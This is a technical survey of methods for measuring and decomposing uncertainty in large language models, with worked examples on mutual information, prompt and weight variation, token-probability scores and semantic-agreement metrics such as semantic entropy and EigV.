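For an ensemble, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. High mutual information therefore implies high entropy. If there is only one right answer, high entropy also implies high epistemic uncertainty.

This reasoning also fails when several answers may be right. In the earlier pair of models, one is certain of heads and the other of tails, so their mutual information is log 2. If the coin is fair, their average prediction is exactly right, with zero KL divergence from the truth. Conversely, if both models give heads a probability of 0.5 for a coin with heads on both sides, their mutual information is zero but the divergence is log 2.

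A Bayesian can reply that this criticism misunderstands mutual information, which measures how spread out the learner's beliefs are rather than the error the learner actually makes. Someone unsure whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails lacks knowledge about the coin, even if their average forecast turns out to be perfect.

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the individual models' predictions from their mean. If the truth were drawn at random from those predictions, this would also be the mean prediction's average divergence from the truth. Mutual information is therefore a forecast of the error, and a mismatch in a single case doesn't refute it. But the forecast is reliable only if the models' predictions are distributed as the truth is. Tomov and colleagues used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as their ensemble, and there is no guarantee that the predictions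 of three commercially developed models trained on similar text are distributed that way. The Bayesian reply therefore defends the concept of mutual information better than it defends estimates from such an ensemble.

The proof also doesn't apply to methods that use information that isn't in *p*, such as answers to altered prompts, other models' answers or the model's internal activations. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, groups existing methods for isolating aleatoric uncertainty into those that vary the input and those that pool several models. It calls for methods that need less computation because medical systems have to respond quickly.

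### Varying the prompt

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France. The model under test then answers each clarified question. The entropy of the averaged answers is the sum of two parts, the disagreement between answers to different clarifications and the average entropy of the answers to each one. This is the ensemble formula with the labels swapped, so the disagreement counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the remaining entropy as epistemic.

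Suppose the model gives one name with certainty when the question specifies the United States and another when it specifies France. The average of the two answer distributions has an entropy of 0.69, all of which comes from disagreement between them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model instead assigns equal probability to the same two names whichever country the question specifies, the distributions do not disagree and the 0.69 is epistemic.

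Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric score could identify ambiguous inputs to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, which is based on real Google queries, and AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions they generated with ChatGPT. AUROC here is the probability that a random ambiguous input scores higher than a random clear one.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
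|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Aleatoric score from an ensemble of prompts with different worked examples | 0.54 | not tested |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much the method depends on the clarifying model. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read the relevant Wikipedia pages. If the clarifying model has no information about a film's remake, it won't generate a question about which version the user means, and this lowers the aleatoric score.

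The method also assumes that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from ambiguous input. The request for a princess in *Frozen* is clear but has two correct answers, Elsa and Anna. The model's answers would still vary between them after clarification, and the formula would count that variation as epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty left after clarification is not epistemic in the usual sense, and their tests of the split cover only the aleatoric part.

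In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) vary a different part of the prompt, the worked examples. In-context learning means including such examples, like sentences labelled "joy" or "anger", so that the model can follow the pattern. They draw several sets of examples and, for each set, collect the ten top-ranked answers from beam search, a method of finding high-probability texts. From these they build a distribution over the labels. They count disagreement between sets of examples as aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy within a set as epistemic uncertainty.

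They tested the scores on five classification datasets, using Llama 2 models of three sizes and two ways of choosing examples. The epistemic score predicted misclassification better than the aleatoric score in 26 of the 30 combinations. On a set of film-review sentences, with the largest model and examples covering every label, the AUROC was 0.85 for the epistemic score, 0.70 for the aleatoric score and 0.68 for semantic entropy.

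Another of their experiments suggests a problem with the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They replaced the examples for an emotion-labelling task with examples from a test of grammatical judgement, and tested how well each score detected the unsuitable examples. Uncertainty caused by the examples is aleatoric under their definition, yet the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.94 and the aleatoric score only 0.61. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the large variability the examples already have. A simpler explanation is that bad examples make the model less certain within every set of examples, and the formula counts that uncertainty as epistemic.

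Ling and colleagues' method assumes that beam-search answers can stand in for sampling different model parameters, although the weights never change. They say it may work only for tasks such as classification, because in longer text it is hard to tell which tokens contain the answer. Like Ling and colleagues, Hou and colleagues varied the worked examples, but they did so as a substitute for an ensemble and labelled the disagreement epistemic and the remainder aleatoric. The two papers give opposite labels to the results of nearly the same procedure. Hou and colleagues' aleatoric score averaged 0.13 on both ambiguous and clear questions.

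### Comparing the model with other models

Another approach is to use a much larger model from the same family as a substitute for the unknown *p\**, as Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) do in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. When the small model is uncertain about a token, they label its uncertainty epistemic if the large model is nearly certain and "aleatoric-like" if the large model is uncertain too. For example, anyone who knows Swedish geography can almost certainly predict the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations.

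They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the small model's activations, without running the large model. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training had ended, so the large model could not have memorised it. For tokens where Llama 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 with Llama 65B as the reference. Classifying the same tokens by the best threshold on the small model's own entropy gave an AUROC of 0.54. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on computer code, so what it had learned was not limited to Wikipedia prose.

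This result is compatible with the impossibility proof because the activations contain information that *p* doesn't. The test was easier than it sounds because it left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was neither near zero nor as high as the small model's. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The result also concerns uncertainty about the next token rather than the whole answer, and much of that uncertainty is about phrasing.

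The labels rely on the large model being close to the truth. If the large model also lacks a fact, the method labels the shared gap as aleatoric uncertainty, a limitation that Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. The method also starts from tokens where the small model is uncertain, so it can't find confident errors.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* tries to detect confident errors by comparing a model's answers with those of other models of similar size. Its aleatoric score is one minus the average similarity between the model's own answers. Its total score is one minus the average similarity between those answers and the group's answers, and its epistemic score is the total minus the aleatoric. For example, if a model always gives the same answer and a quarter of the group's answers match it, the aleatoric score is 0 and the total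 and epistemic scores are both 0.75. The group in the main experiments was five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each model answered twice.

The formula treats the average of the group as the truth. If the models have all learned the same misconception from the same websites, the epistemic score will be zero. The epistemic score, which is the total score minus the aleatoric score, can also be wrong when the group is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, while the other models always give the right one. If matching answers have similarity 1 and all others 0, the model's similarity to itself is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and its similarity to the others is 0.6. The aleatoric score is 0.48 and the total 0.40, so the epistemic score is −0.08. The model lacks knowledge that the others have, but the formula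 counts all of its uncertainty as aleatoric. The total score avoids this problem, and the paper recommends it for deciding when to abstain. The paper finds the epistemic score most informative for tasks with a unique correct answer, which are also the tasks where the impossibility proof doesn't apply.

### Showing the model a possible answer

Pairs of answers contain information that single answers lack. Someone who knows that a coin has the same face on both sides, but not which face, will give heads a probability of 0.5, just as they would for a fair coin. But their forecasts for two tosses of each coin will differ. For the fair coin, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25. For the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 0.5, and mixed pairs are impossible. Seeing the first toss changes the forecast for the second only if there was something to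 learn about the coin.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They put a possible answer into the prompt and ask the question again. If the model has learned the answer, its distribution over answers should stay the same. Otherwise, the distribution should shift towards the suggestion. This assumes that suggestions change a model's answers only when it hasn't learned the answer. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. In their tests on ambiguous questions, the method did about as poorly as semantic entropy. *Complementing Self-Consistency* reports that its gains occur mainly on questions with several right answers and are limited on ordinary questions with one.

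Ahdritz and colleagues tested a similar idea on single tokens. They placed a candidate continuation before a second copy of the prompt and measured whether the model copied it. A small model trained on artificial questions behaved as the theory predicts. It copied the supplied answer, even a wrong one, when the question was of a type with fixed answers, and ignored it when answers of that type were random.

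The test worked less well on real models. With Llama 7B, it predicted the larger model's labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. With Pythia, another family of models, it did no better than entropy. The test also depends on formatting as well as on what the model has learned. In one Llama comparison, removing the special tokens that mark document boundaries reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

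*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) instead trains the model on pairs of expert answers to each question, letting it see one answer while it predicts the other. Seeing one answer improves a well-calibrated model's prediction of the other only if the model hasn't already learned how likely experts are to give each answer. The paper proves that the size of this improvement gives confidence intervals for the true probabilities and a test for answers whose true probability is zero. The method separates the kinds of uncertainty, which *p* alone can't do, but it requires two independent answers to each training question, which ordinary web text rarely supplies. It also requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, although for yes-or-no questions a separate set of paired answers can replace that assumption. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency*, the experiments in *Experts Don't Cheat* used only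 synthetic data.

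## Sorting uncertainty by the stage of generation it comes from

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over labels by naming an uncertainty after what they varied to measure it. The ensemble formula measures disagreement between the members of a group. The members are phrasings of one question in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) and decoding strategies in *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), which uses variance instead of entropy. Both papers call the disagreement "epistemic", the usual label when the members are separately trained models, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what was varied.

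In June 2026, Ou and colleagues published a classification of uncertainty by source, which avoids the dispute over how to label disagreement between sets of worked examples. Hou's and Ling's groups had given it opposite labels. Ou and colleagues place both groups' main methods under input and decoding. An earlier survey by Liu and colleagues also puts the two together, under input.

### Four sources in two equations

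Ou and colleagues describe generation with two equations:

*T* = *P*(*x*, *θ*) and *y* = *f*(*T*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *θ* the weights, *T* the sequence of token-level distributions, *f* the decoding process and *y* the answer. The first four are sources of uncertainty, and the last column of the table gives one possible way to measure each.

| Source | What varies | What stays fixed | A way to measure it |
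|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | Weights and decoding rule | Ask in several wordings and compare the greedy answers |
| Parameter | The weights | Prompt and decoding rule | Ask several versions of the model and compare the greedy answers |
| Token-level | Nothing has to vary | Prompt and weights | Compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities |
| Decoding | The random draws, or the rule itself | Prompt, weights and distributions | Sample repeatedly, or compare rules |

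Parameter uncertainty is the hardest to measure because measuring it requires several versions of a model, and training even one can be very expensive. For large models, researchers often make these versions with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

The sources of uncertainty affect one another. The prompt and the weights together determine the token-level distributions, and those distributions limit what decoding can do. If one token has all the probability, every sampling rule will pick it. Ou and colleagues see no significant causal link between the prompt and the weights.

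They also discuss reasoning uncertainty, meaning variation in the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They treat it as a product of the four basic sources rather than a fifth, and say it builds up as token-level and decoding uncertainty carry over from one step to the next.

### Changing one thing at a time

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* uses a similar classification with three sources (input, knowledge and decoding) and measures each by computing semantic entropy while keeping the other two fixed. For input, a small OpenAI model wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the tested model answered each one with greedy decoding. For knowledge, five LoRA versions of the model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, answered the original question with greedy decoding. For decoding, the unmodified model answered the original question five times at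 temperature 0.7.

The paper then tested how well each score separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset and model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
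| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The knowledge score was no better than chance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where missing knowledge should matter most. This is likely because the five versions started from the same weights and trained for a single pass over the same data, so they probably lacked the same facts. The paper states that such an ensemble is only a practical approximation of the full range of plausible weights.

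On GSM8K, two of the scores for Gemma were well below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to vary less than right ones. The paper suggests that the model was confidently following incorrect reasoning. It also gives two rules for deciding whether an answer is correct, word overlap in the main text and mutual entailment in the appendix, so it is hard to tell how much the labels affected these results.

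The input and decoding scores help somewhat to predict errors. In the paper's test on TriviaQA, which sorted questions into nine groups by the two scores, the model failed on 17% of the questions in the group where both were low and on 83% where both were high. But this doesn't show that the wording or the sampling caused the errors. A model that has barely learned a fact may change its answer when either the wording or the random seed changes. The paper says that its three scores are diagnostic and do not add up to a total.

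A more basic problem is that the input score doesn't reliably show whether a question is ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats a high score as a sign that the question is underspecified and recommends asking the user to clarify. But its paraphrases are supposed to preserve the meaning, and a faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous. A model that always assumes the United States will give the same name for five wordings of "Who is the president of this country?", so its input score will be zero. A weak model might answer "What is the capital of Scotland?" correctly but get "capital scotland" wrong, which would raise the score even though the request is clear.

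Paraphrases measure a model's sensitivity to wording, while clarifications of the kind Hou's group used measure ambiguity in the input. Ou and colleagues include both under input uncertainty. The two need different remedies, because asking the user a follow-up question won't fix a model's sensitivity to wording.

### Other ways to divide the process

Liu and colleagues also use four categories: input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty is the variation between sampling runs, so it combines what Ou's group separates into token-level and decoding uncertainty. Reasoning has its own category, which also covers answers that depend on retrieved documents. Liu's group also applies the textbook terms, classing input uncertainty as aleatoric, parameter uncertainty as epistemic, and the other two as mixtures.

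Ou and colleagues use "parameter uncertainty" to mean variation in the output across plausible sets of weights. Liu and colleagues use the same term for uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data, including cases where the model has learned something incorrectly. If every plausible set of weights contains the same false information, there is no parameter uncertainty under the first definition but a serious case of it under the second.

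*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) begins with human language, which is also produced in stages. A person responding to a text first infers its meaning, then decides what to say, and then puts it into words. Each step can have more than one outcome. "The fish is ready to eat" has two meanings. People of different backgrounds give different answers to "Should we have guns at home?", even though the question has only one meaning. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. All three steps create variation in the data a model learns from.

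Baan and colleagues then add three model-side sources: model design, parameter estimation, and differences between the training data and later inputs. They list the decoding algorithm under design, as one of the modeller's choices. They treat reducibility as a separate dimension because uncertainty from either data or the model can be reducible or not, depending on what the practitioner does. For example, stricter instructions to human annotators can make their answers vary less, although textbooks would call that variation irreducible. They therefore don't assume that data uncertainty is always aleatoric or that model uncertainty is always epistemic.

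In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) sort uncertainty by what a system should do next. They limit the sources to three that occur often in real questions, can be separated in a dataset, and call for different actions. If a question is clear and has one right answer, the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and the system should abstain or look the answer up. If a clear question has several right answers, as when someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, the uncertainty is called output variability, and the system can confidently give any of them. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user to clarify it.

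This classification leaves out some sources that other researchers have proposed, such as stochastic decoding, because many of them are hard to isolate, depend on the model or correlate closely with one another. Two of its three categories concern the question itself, which makes it quite different from a division into stages. Whether a question is ambiguous, for example, should not depend on a model's weights or decoding rules.

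Herbold and Lemmerich describe how to specify a measurement of uncertainty, but they don't divide the uncertainty among its sources. They represent every possible prompt, answer and interpretation as a path through one tree whose branches are possible next tokens. A filter selects the part of the tree to study. To study only the answers to one prompt, an analyst would keep the paths that begin with that prompt and stop where the answer ends. An objective then determines which texts count as equivalent. It may require identical strings, group texts into semantic classes or give each pair a degree of similarity. Ordinary entropy and semantic entropy use the same filter with different objectives. Herbold and Lemmerich keep the weights fixed in the main framework and leave variation in them as a possible extension.

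| Classification | What it separates | What it merges or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Prompt, weights, token-level distributions, decoding | Merges ambiguity with sensitivity to wording; derives reasoning from the other sources |
| Liu and colleagues | Input, reasoning, parameters, prediction | Merges token-level distributions with decoding |
| Baan and colleagues | Three steps of human language production, three model sources, and reducibility | Merges the decoding rule with model design |
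| Goloburda and colleagues | Model knowledge, output variability, input ambiguity | Leaves out decoding and sensitivity to wording |
| Herbold and Lemmerich | Prompt, answer, interpretation | Merges token-level distributions with decoding; keeps the weights fixed |
| *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* | Input, knowledge, decoding | Merges knowledge gaps with disagreement between versions of the weights |

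The surveys' categories don't always map onto each other, because the surveys sometimes disagree about where a particular method belongs. Liu and colleagues list a version of the Mahalanobis measure of distance from the training data under prediction uncertainty, while Ou and colleagues list it under input and decoding. They also disagree about P(True), a method of asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Liu and colleagues put it under prediction uncertainty, but Ou and colleagues give it no source because it relies on the model's self-assessment and doesn't measure variation at any stage.

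### How large each share is

This constructed example, small enough to work by hand, shows how much each source contributes to the uncertainty. A model answers a question with a single token, A or B. The prompt has two possible wordings and the model has two possible sets of weights. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the probability of A for each.

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Average |
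|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Let the outcome be 1 if the answer is A and 0 if it is B. Under plain sampling, A appears 65% of the time overall, so the variance of the outcome is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. This variance can be split into parts that add up to it exactly.

- **Sampling.** When the prompt and weights are fixed and A has probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its average over the four cells is 0.195.
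- **Prompt.** The row averages are 0.80 and 0.50. Each is 0.15 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225.
- **Weights.** The column averages are 0.75 and 0.55. Each is 0.10 from the overall average, which gives 0.10² = 0.01.

These add up to 0.2275. Nothing is left over, because changing the weights lowers the probability of A by 0.2 for either prompt.

With greedy decoding, the model answers A in the three cells where *p* is above 0.5 and B in the other. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and none of it comes from sampling. The row averages are 1 and 0.5, as are the column averages, so the prompt and the weights contribute 0.0625 each. The remaining 0.0625 comes from their interaction, because the model answers B only when it has both prompt 2 and weights 2. The table also includes sampling at temperature 0.5, with figures rounded to four places.

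| Decoding rule | Sampling | Prompt | Weights | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.1950 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1423 | 0.0433 | 0.0174 | 0.0036 | 0.2067 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The prompt accounts for 10% of the variance under plain sampling, 21% at temperature 0.5 and 33% under greedy decoding, even though the model's token probabilities are equally sensitive to the prompt in all three cases. So a claim that a model's uncertainty comes "mostly from sampling" or "largely from the prompt" has no definite meaning without a stated decoding rule.

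The shares also depend on how often each prompt occurs. If 90% of users write prompt 1, the part due to the prompt under plain sampling falls from 0.0225 to 0.0081. A researcher who generates paraphrases with a language model is therefore also assuming, perhaps without meaning to, how often users write each one.

When sources of uncertainty interact, the result of a test that changes only one of them depends on how the others are fixed. With greedy decoding and weights 1, switching between the prompts never changes the answer, so the measured input uncertainty is zero. With weights 2, switching always changes the answer, and the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. Both results are correct for the weights used.

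Published shares have similar limits. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* compared five decoding strategies and found that differences between them accounted for 65% to 72% of the variation in two base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and 39% to 51% in instruction-tuned models. The comparison between models is informative because the same strategies were used for all of them. But the percentages would probably change if, say, a more cautious strategy replaced a high-temperature one.

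### Where the stages run together

The constructed example has a part for sampling but no separate parts for token-level and decoding uncertainty. This follows from the equations of Ou and colleagues. If *T* = *P*(*x*, *θ*), then fixing the prompt and the weights also fixes the token-level distributions, so *T* has no variance of its own to contribute. Token-level uncertainty must then mean the spread of those distributions, which produces varied answers only when a decoder samples from them. The 0.195 in the example is an average of *p*(1 − *p*), so one can calculate it from token probabilities alone, but it disappears under greedy decoding even though those probabilities stay the same.

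One can measure uncertainty separately in the distributions, using entropy, and in the sampled answers, using variance or entropy. But adding the two measurements would count the same uncertainty twice, because they describe two steps in the same process.

Token-level uncertainty is even harder to separate from the effects of decoding in longer answers, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next distribution. Suppose, in another constructed example, that the first token is C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. After C the next token is certain, and after D there are two equally likely tokens. Greedy decoding selects C, so the entropies at the two steps are 0.67 and 0, for a sum of 0.67. If a sampled answer begins with D, the entropies are 0.67 and 0.69, for a sum of 1.37. The prompt and the weights are the same in both cases, so a token-level score computed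 from one answer also depends on which tokens were selected during decoding.

Ou and colleagues allow for this by including the accumulation of context in *f*. This makes *f* more realistic, but the sequence *T* then depends on earlier choices by *f* as well as on *x* and *θ*, so the two equations no longer describe consecutive stages.

One possible fix uses Herbold and Lemmerich's tree. Let *T* be the whole tree, with a distribution at every point that any answer could reach. The prompt and the weights determine *T*, and decoding follows a path through it. In the example with C and D, the entropy of the whole tree is 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.95, whichever answer the model gives.

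This defines the entropy, but researchers generally can't use it to measure entropy because there are too many possible texts. Herbold and Lemmerich note that one OpenAI vocabulary has 199,997 tokens, which allows about 40 billion different texts of just two tokens. Researchers therefore have to estimate the entropy from a sample of paths, using a decoding rule to choose them.

Temperature is also hard to place. Ou and colleagues assign it to decoding, but it acts before a token is drawn, and Herbold and Lemmerich list decoding settings among the things the model depends on. Either choice is workable, but a researcher who moves temperature from *f* to *T* will report different token-level entropies for the same system.

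### Fixed weights and missing knowledge

Parameter uncertainty poses a different problem because a deployed model has only one set of weights. In the first constructed example, someone who always uses weights 1 with plain sampling will see a variance of 0.165 from sampling, 0.0225 from the prompt and none from the weights. Ou and colleagues reply that the deployed weights are one draw from the many that training might have produced. This view is reasonable, because if a second training run would have led to a different answer, the data probably didn't settle the question, and a user may want to know that.

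But a reported figure for a model's parameter uncertainty depends on which alternative models the researcher chose. Five LoRA versions of one model cover a narrow range, and independently trained networks cover a wider one. Including other designs widens the range further, though Baan and colleagues classify that variation separately from uncertainty about the parameters of a given design.

A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't belong to any single stage of generation. If a model has a weak grasp of a fact, its token probabilities may be nearly equal, its sampled answers may vary, rewording the question may change the answer, and retrained versions may disagree. All four sources then seem to contribute, though the cause is the same. The gap can also produce no sign of uncertainty at any stage. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* reports that Gemma 3 27B, asked for Walter Matthau's first film,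 consistently answered "The Gangster", while the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". The paper considers both an unclear question and missing knowledge as explanations, but the consistency of the answers isn't enough to tell which is right.

A remedy aimed at one stage may therefore miss the cause. The same paper recommends changing the sampling strategy when decoding uncertainty is high, and one of its examples supports this. When asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*, the model correctly named John Astin under greedy decoding but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled. In the constructed example, switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding raises the frequency of A from 65% to 75%. This helps if A is the right answer, but if A is wrong, the model makes more mistakes and its answers vary less, so the mistakes are harder to notice.

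Goloburda and colleagues' category of model knowledge is closer to what an operator needs to know, because it indicates when to abstain or search. They can assign a question to this category because they built the question to have exactly one right answer. A deployed system isn't told whether a question has exactly one right answer, and Tomov's group proved that it can't determine this from the distribution of its own answers.

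## How uncertainty scores are computed

An operator can take several measurements without knowing whether a question has one right answer. The software may report the probability of each token in an answer. The operator can also ask the question repeatedly, change the prompt or the weights, or ask the model to rate its own answer. Each measurement is the basis for a family of scores. The families require different access to the model and are sensitive to different stages of generation.

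### Token probabilities

The scores that require the least computation use a single answer and the probabilities of its tokens, which the model has already computed. The sequence probability of an answer with *n* tokens is the product of the token probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The uncertainty score can be either 1 minus this product or the product's negative logarithm, −Σ log *p*ᵢ, and both rank answers in the same order.

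Long answers tend to have a low sequence probability because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer 0.35 and a thirty-token answer 0.04. The model is equally sure of each token, but a user who asked for full sentences would see much higher uncertainty than one who asked for a single word.

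Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms before undoing them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Perplexity is 1.11 for all three answers. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Kuhn and colleagues point out that normalising for length assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. That can be wrong for trivia questions, where the reference answer is usually short and a long reply may really be more doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise for length but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

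Averaging can also hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 0.2 as the capital of Scotland. The one-word answer has a perplexity of 5. The sentence "The capital of Scotland is Glasgow" has a perplexity of only 1.32 if the other five words have a probability of 0.99 each, although the sequence probability has barely changed (0.19 instead of 0.20). One remedy is to score an answer by its least likely token. Shorinwa and colleagues describe two others. Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS) weights each token by its contribution to the sentence's meaning, and Claim-Conditioned Probability divides an answer into claims and scores each one from its own tokens.

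Mean token entropy is (1/*N*) Σ *H*ᵢ, where *H*ᵢ is the entropy of the distribution over the whole vocabulary at step *i*. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if a single alternative has the other 0.5, but 2.65 if fifty alternatives have 0.01 each. Perplexity is 2 in both cases because it uses only the chosen token's probability.

Customers of a closed model often can't get the whole distribution. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so they put the remaining probability into one extra category. They expected this to make their entropies slightly too low. The underestimate can be larger when the distribution is flat. In the example with fifty alternatives, their procedure would give an entropy of 1.58 instead of 2.65.

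Token scores depend on the token-level distributions and on decoding, because each chosen token changes the next distribution. They include uncertainty about wording even when the meaning is settled, and they can be too low after an early mistake. Shorinwa and colleagues describe answers in which the first token is wrong and every later token is highly probable given the first.

A different failure appears when the model has to produce a random outcome. Toney-Wails and Wails told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without it. Both models answered "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.998. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' tokens had an average entropy of 0.02 bits or less. The low entropy correctly measures how predictable the model's reply is, but a user could mistake it for information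 about the coin.

### Comparing several answers

Agreement scores are computed from several answers to the same prompt, sampled at a temperature above zero. A second program compares the answers in pairs, and a formula turns the comparisons into a score. Most of these formulas need only the text of the answers, so they also work on closed models.

The simplest comparison is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two answers. It ignores word order and handles negation badly. For example, "It is Paris" and "It is not Paris" have a similarity of 0.75.

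Most researchers therefore use a natural-language inference model, a smaller language model trained to compare two texts. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Two answers pass Kuhn and colleagues' two-way test if entailment is the most likely relation in both directions. Lin and Trivedi use a looser rule, requiring only that entailment be more likely than contradiction in each direction. If the model gives entailment 0.3, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0.2 in both directions, the answers share a class under Lin and Trivedi's rule but not under Kuhn's. Papers using different rules can therefore report different numbers of classes for the same samples and inference model.

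### Five samples worked by hand

Suppose a model answers the Scottish question five times. Three answers mean Edinburgh, one means Glasgow and one means Stirling, so the classes have 3, 1 and 1 members. Let the similarity between two answers be 1 if they are in the same class and 0 otherwise, so each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.

The number of semantic sets (NumSet) is 3. Discrete semantic entropy treats the share of samples in each class as its probability:

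−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.2 log 0.2 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.95 nats.

Lin and Trivedi's degree score, Deg, starts by adding up each answer's similarities to all *m* answers. This sum is the answer's degree, *d*ⱼ. Each Edinburgh answer has a degree of 3, and the other two have a degree of 1. The score is

Deg = Σ (*m* − *d*ⱼ) / *m*² = (2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 25 = 0.56.

This is the average distance between answers, where distance is one minus similarity. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, it is also the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different classes.

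The eigenvalue score, EigV, treats the answers as points in a network and their similarities as the strengths of the links. Let *W* be the table of similarities, *D* a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *I* the identity matrix. The normalised graph Laplacian is

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2).

*L* is *I* minus the matrix of similarities, with each similarity divided by the square roots of the two answers' degrees. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of linked answers that has no links to the rest. EigV is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ of *L*.

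The Edinburgh answers form a block of normalised similarities, all equal to 1/3, which gives *L* the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 1. The Glasgow and Stirling answers each give one more eigenvalue of 0. Each of the three zeros adds 1 to the score and the other eigenvalues add nothing, so EigV is 3. The table compares this score with those for other ways of dividing five answers into classes.

| Class sizes | NumSet | Discrete semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
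|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 5 |

With all-or-nothing similarities, EigV equals the number of classes, so neither it nor NumSet can distinguish five answers split into classes of 3, 1 and 1 from five split into 2, 2 and 1. *LUQ* (2024), a paper on scoring long texts, criticises NumSet for taking only whole values. EigV is more useful with graded similarities, for which Lin and Trivedi use the probability of entailment averaged over both directions. For two answers with similarity *w*, EigV is 2/(1 + *w*) and Deg is (1 − *w*)/2.

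The BSkyB question shows the advantage. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the other way round. Suppose the inference model assigns entailment a probability of 0.9 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, so *w* is 0.55. The two-way rule puts the answers in two classes, which gives an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two answers. EigV is 1.29, which is closer to one meaning than to two.

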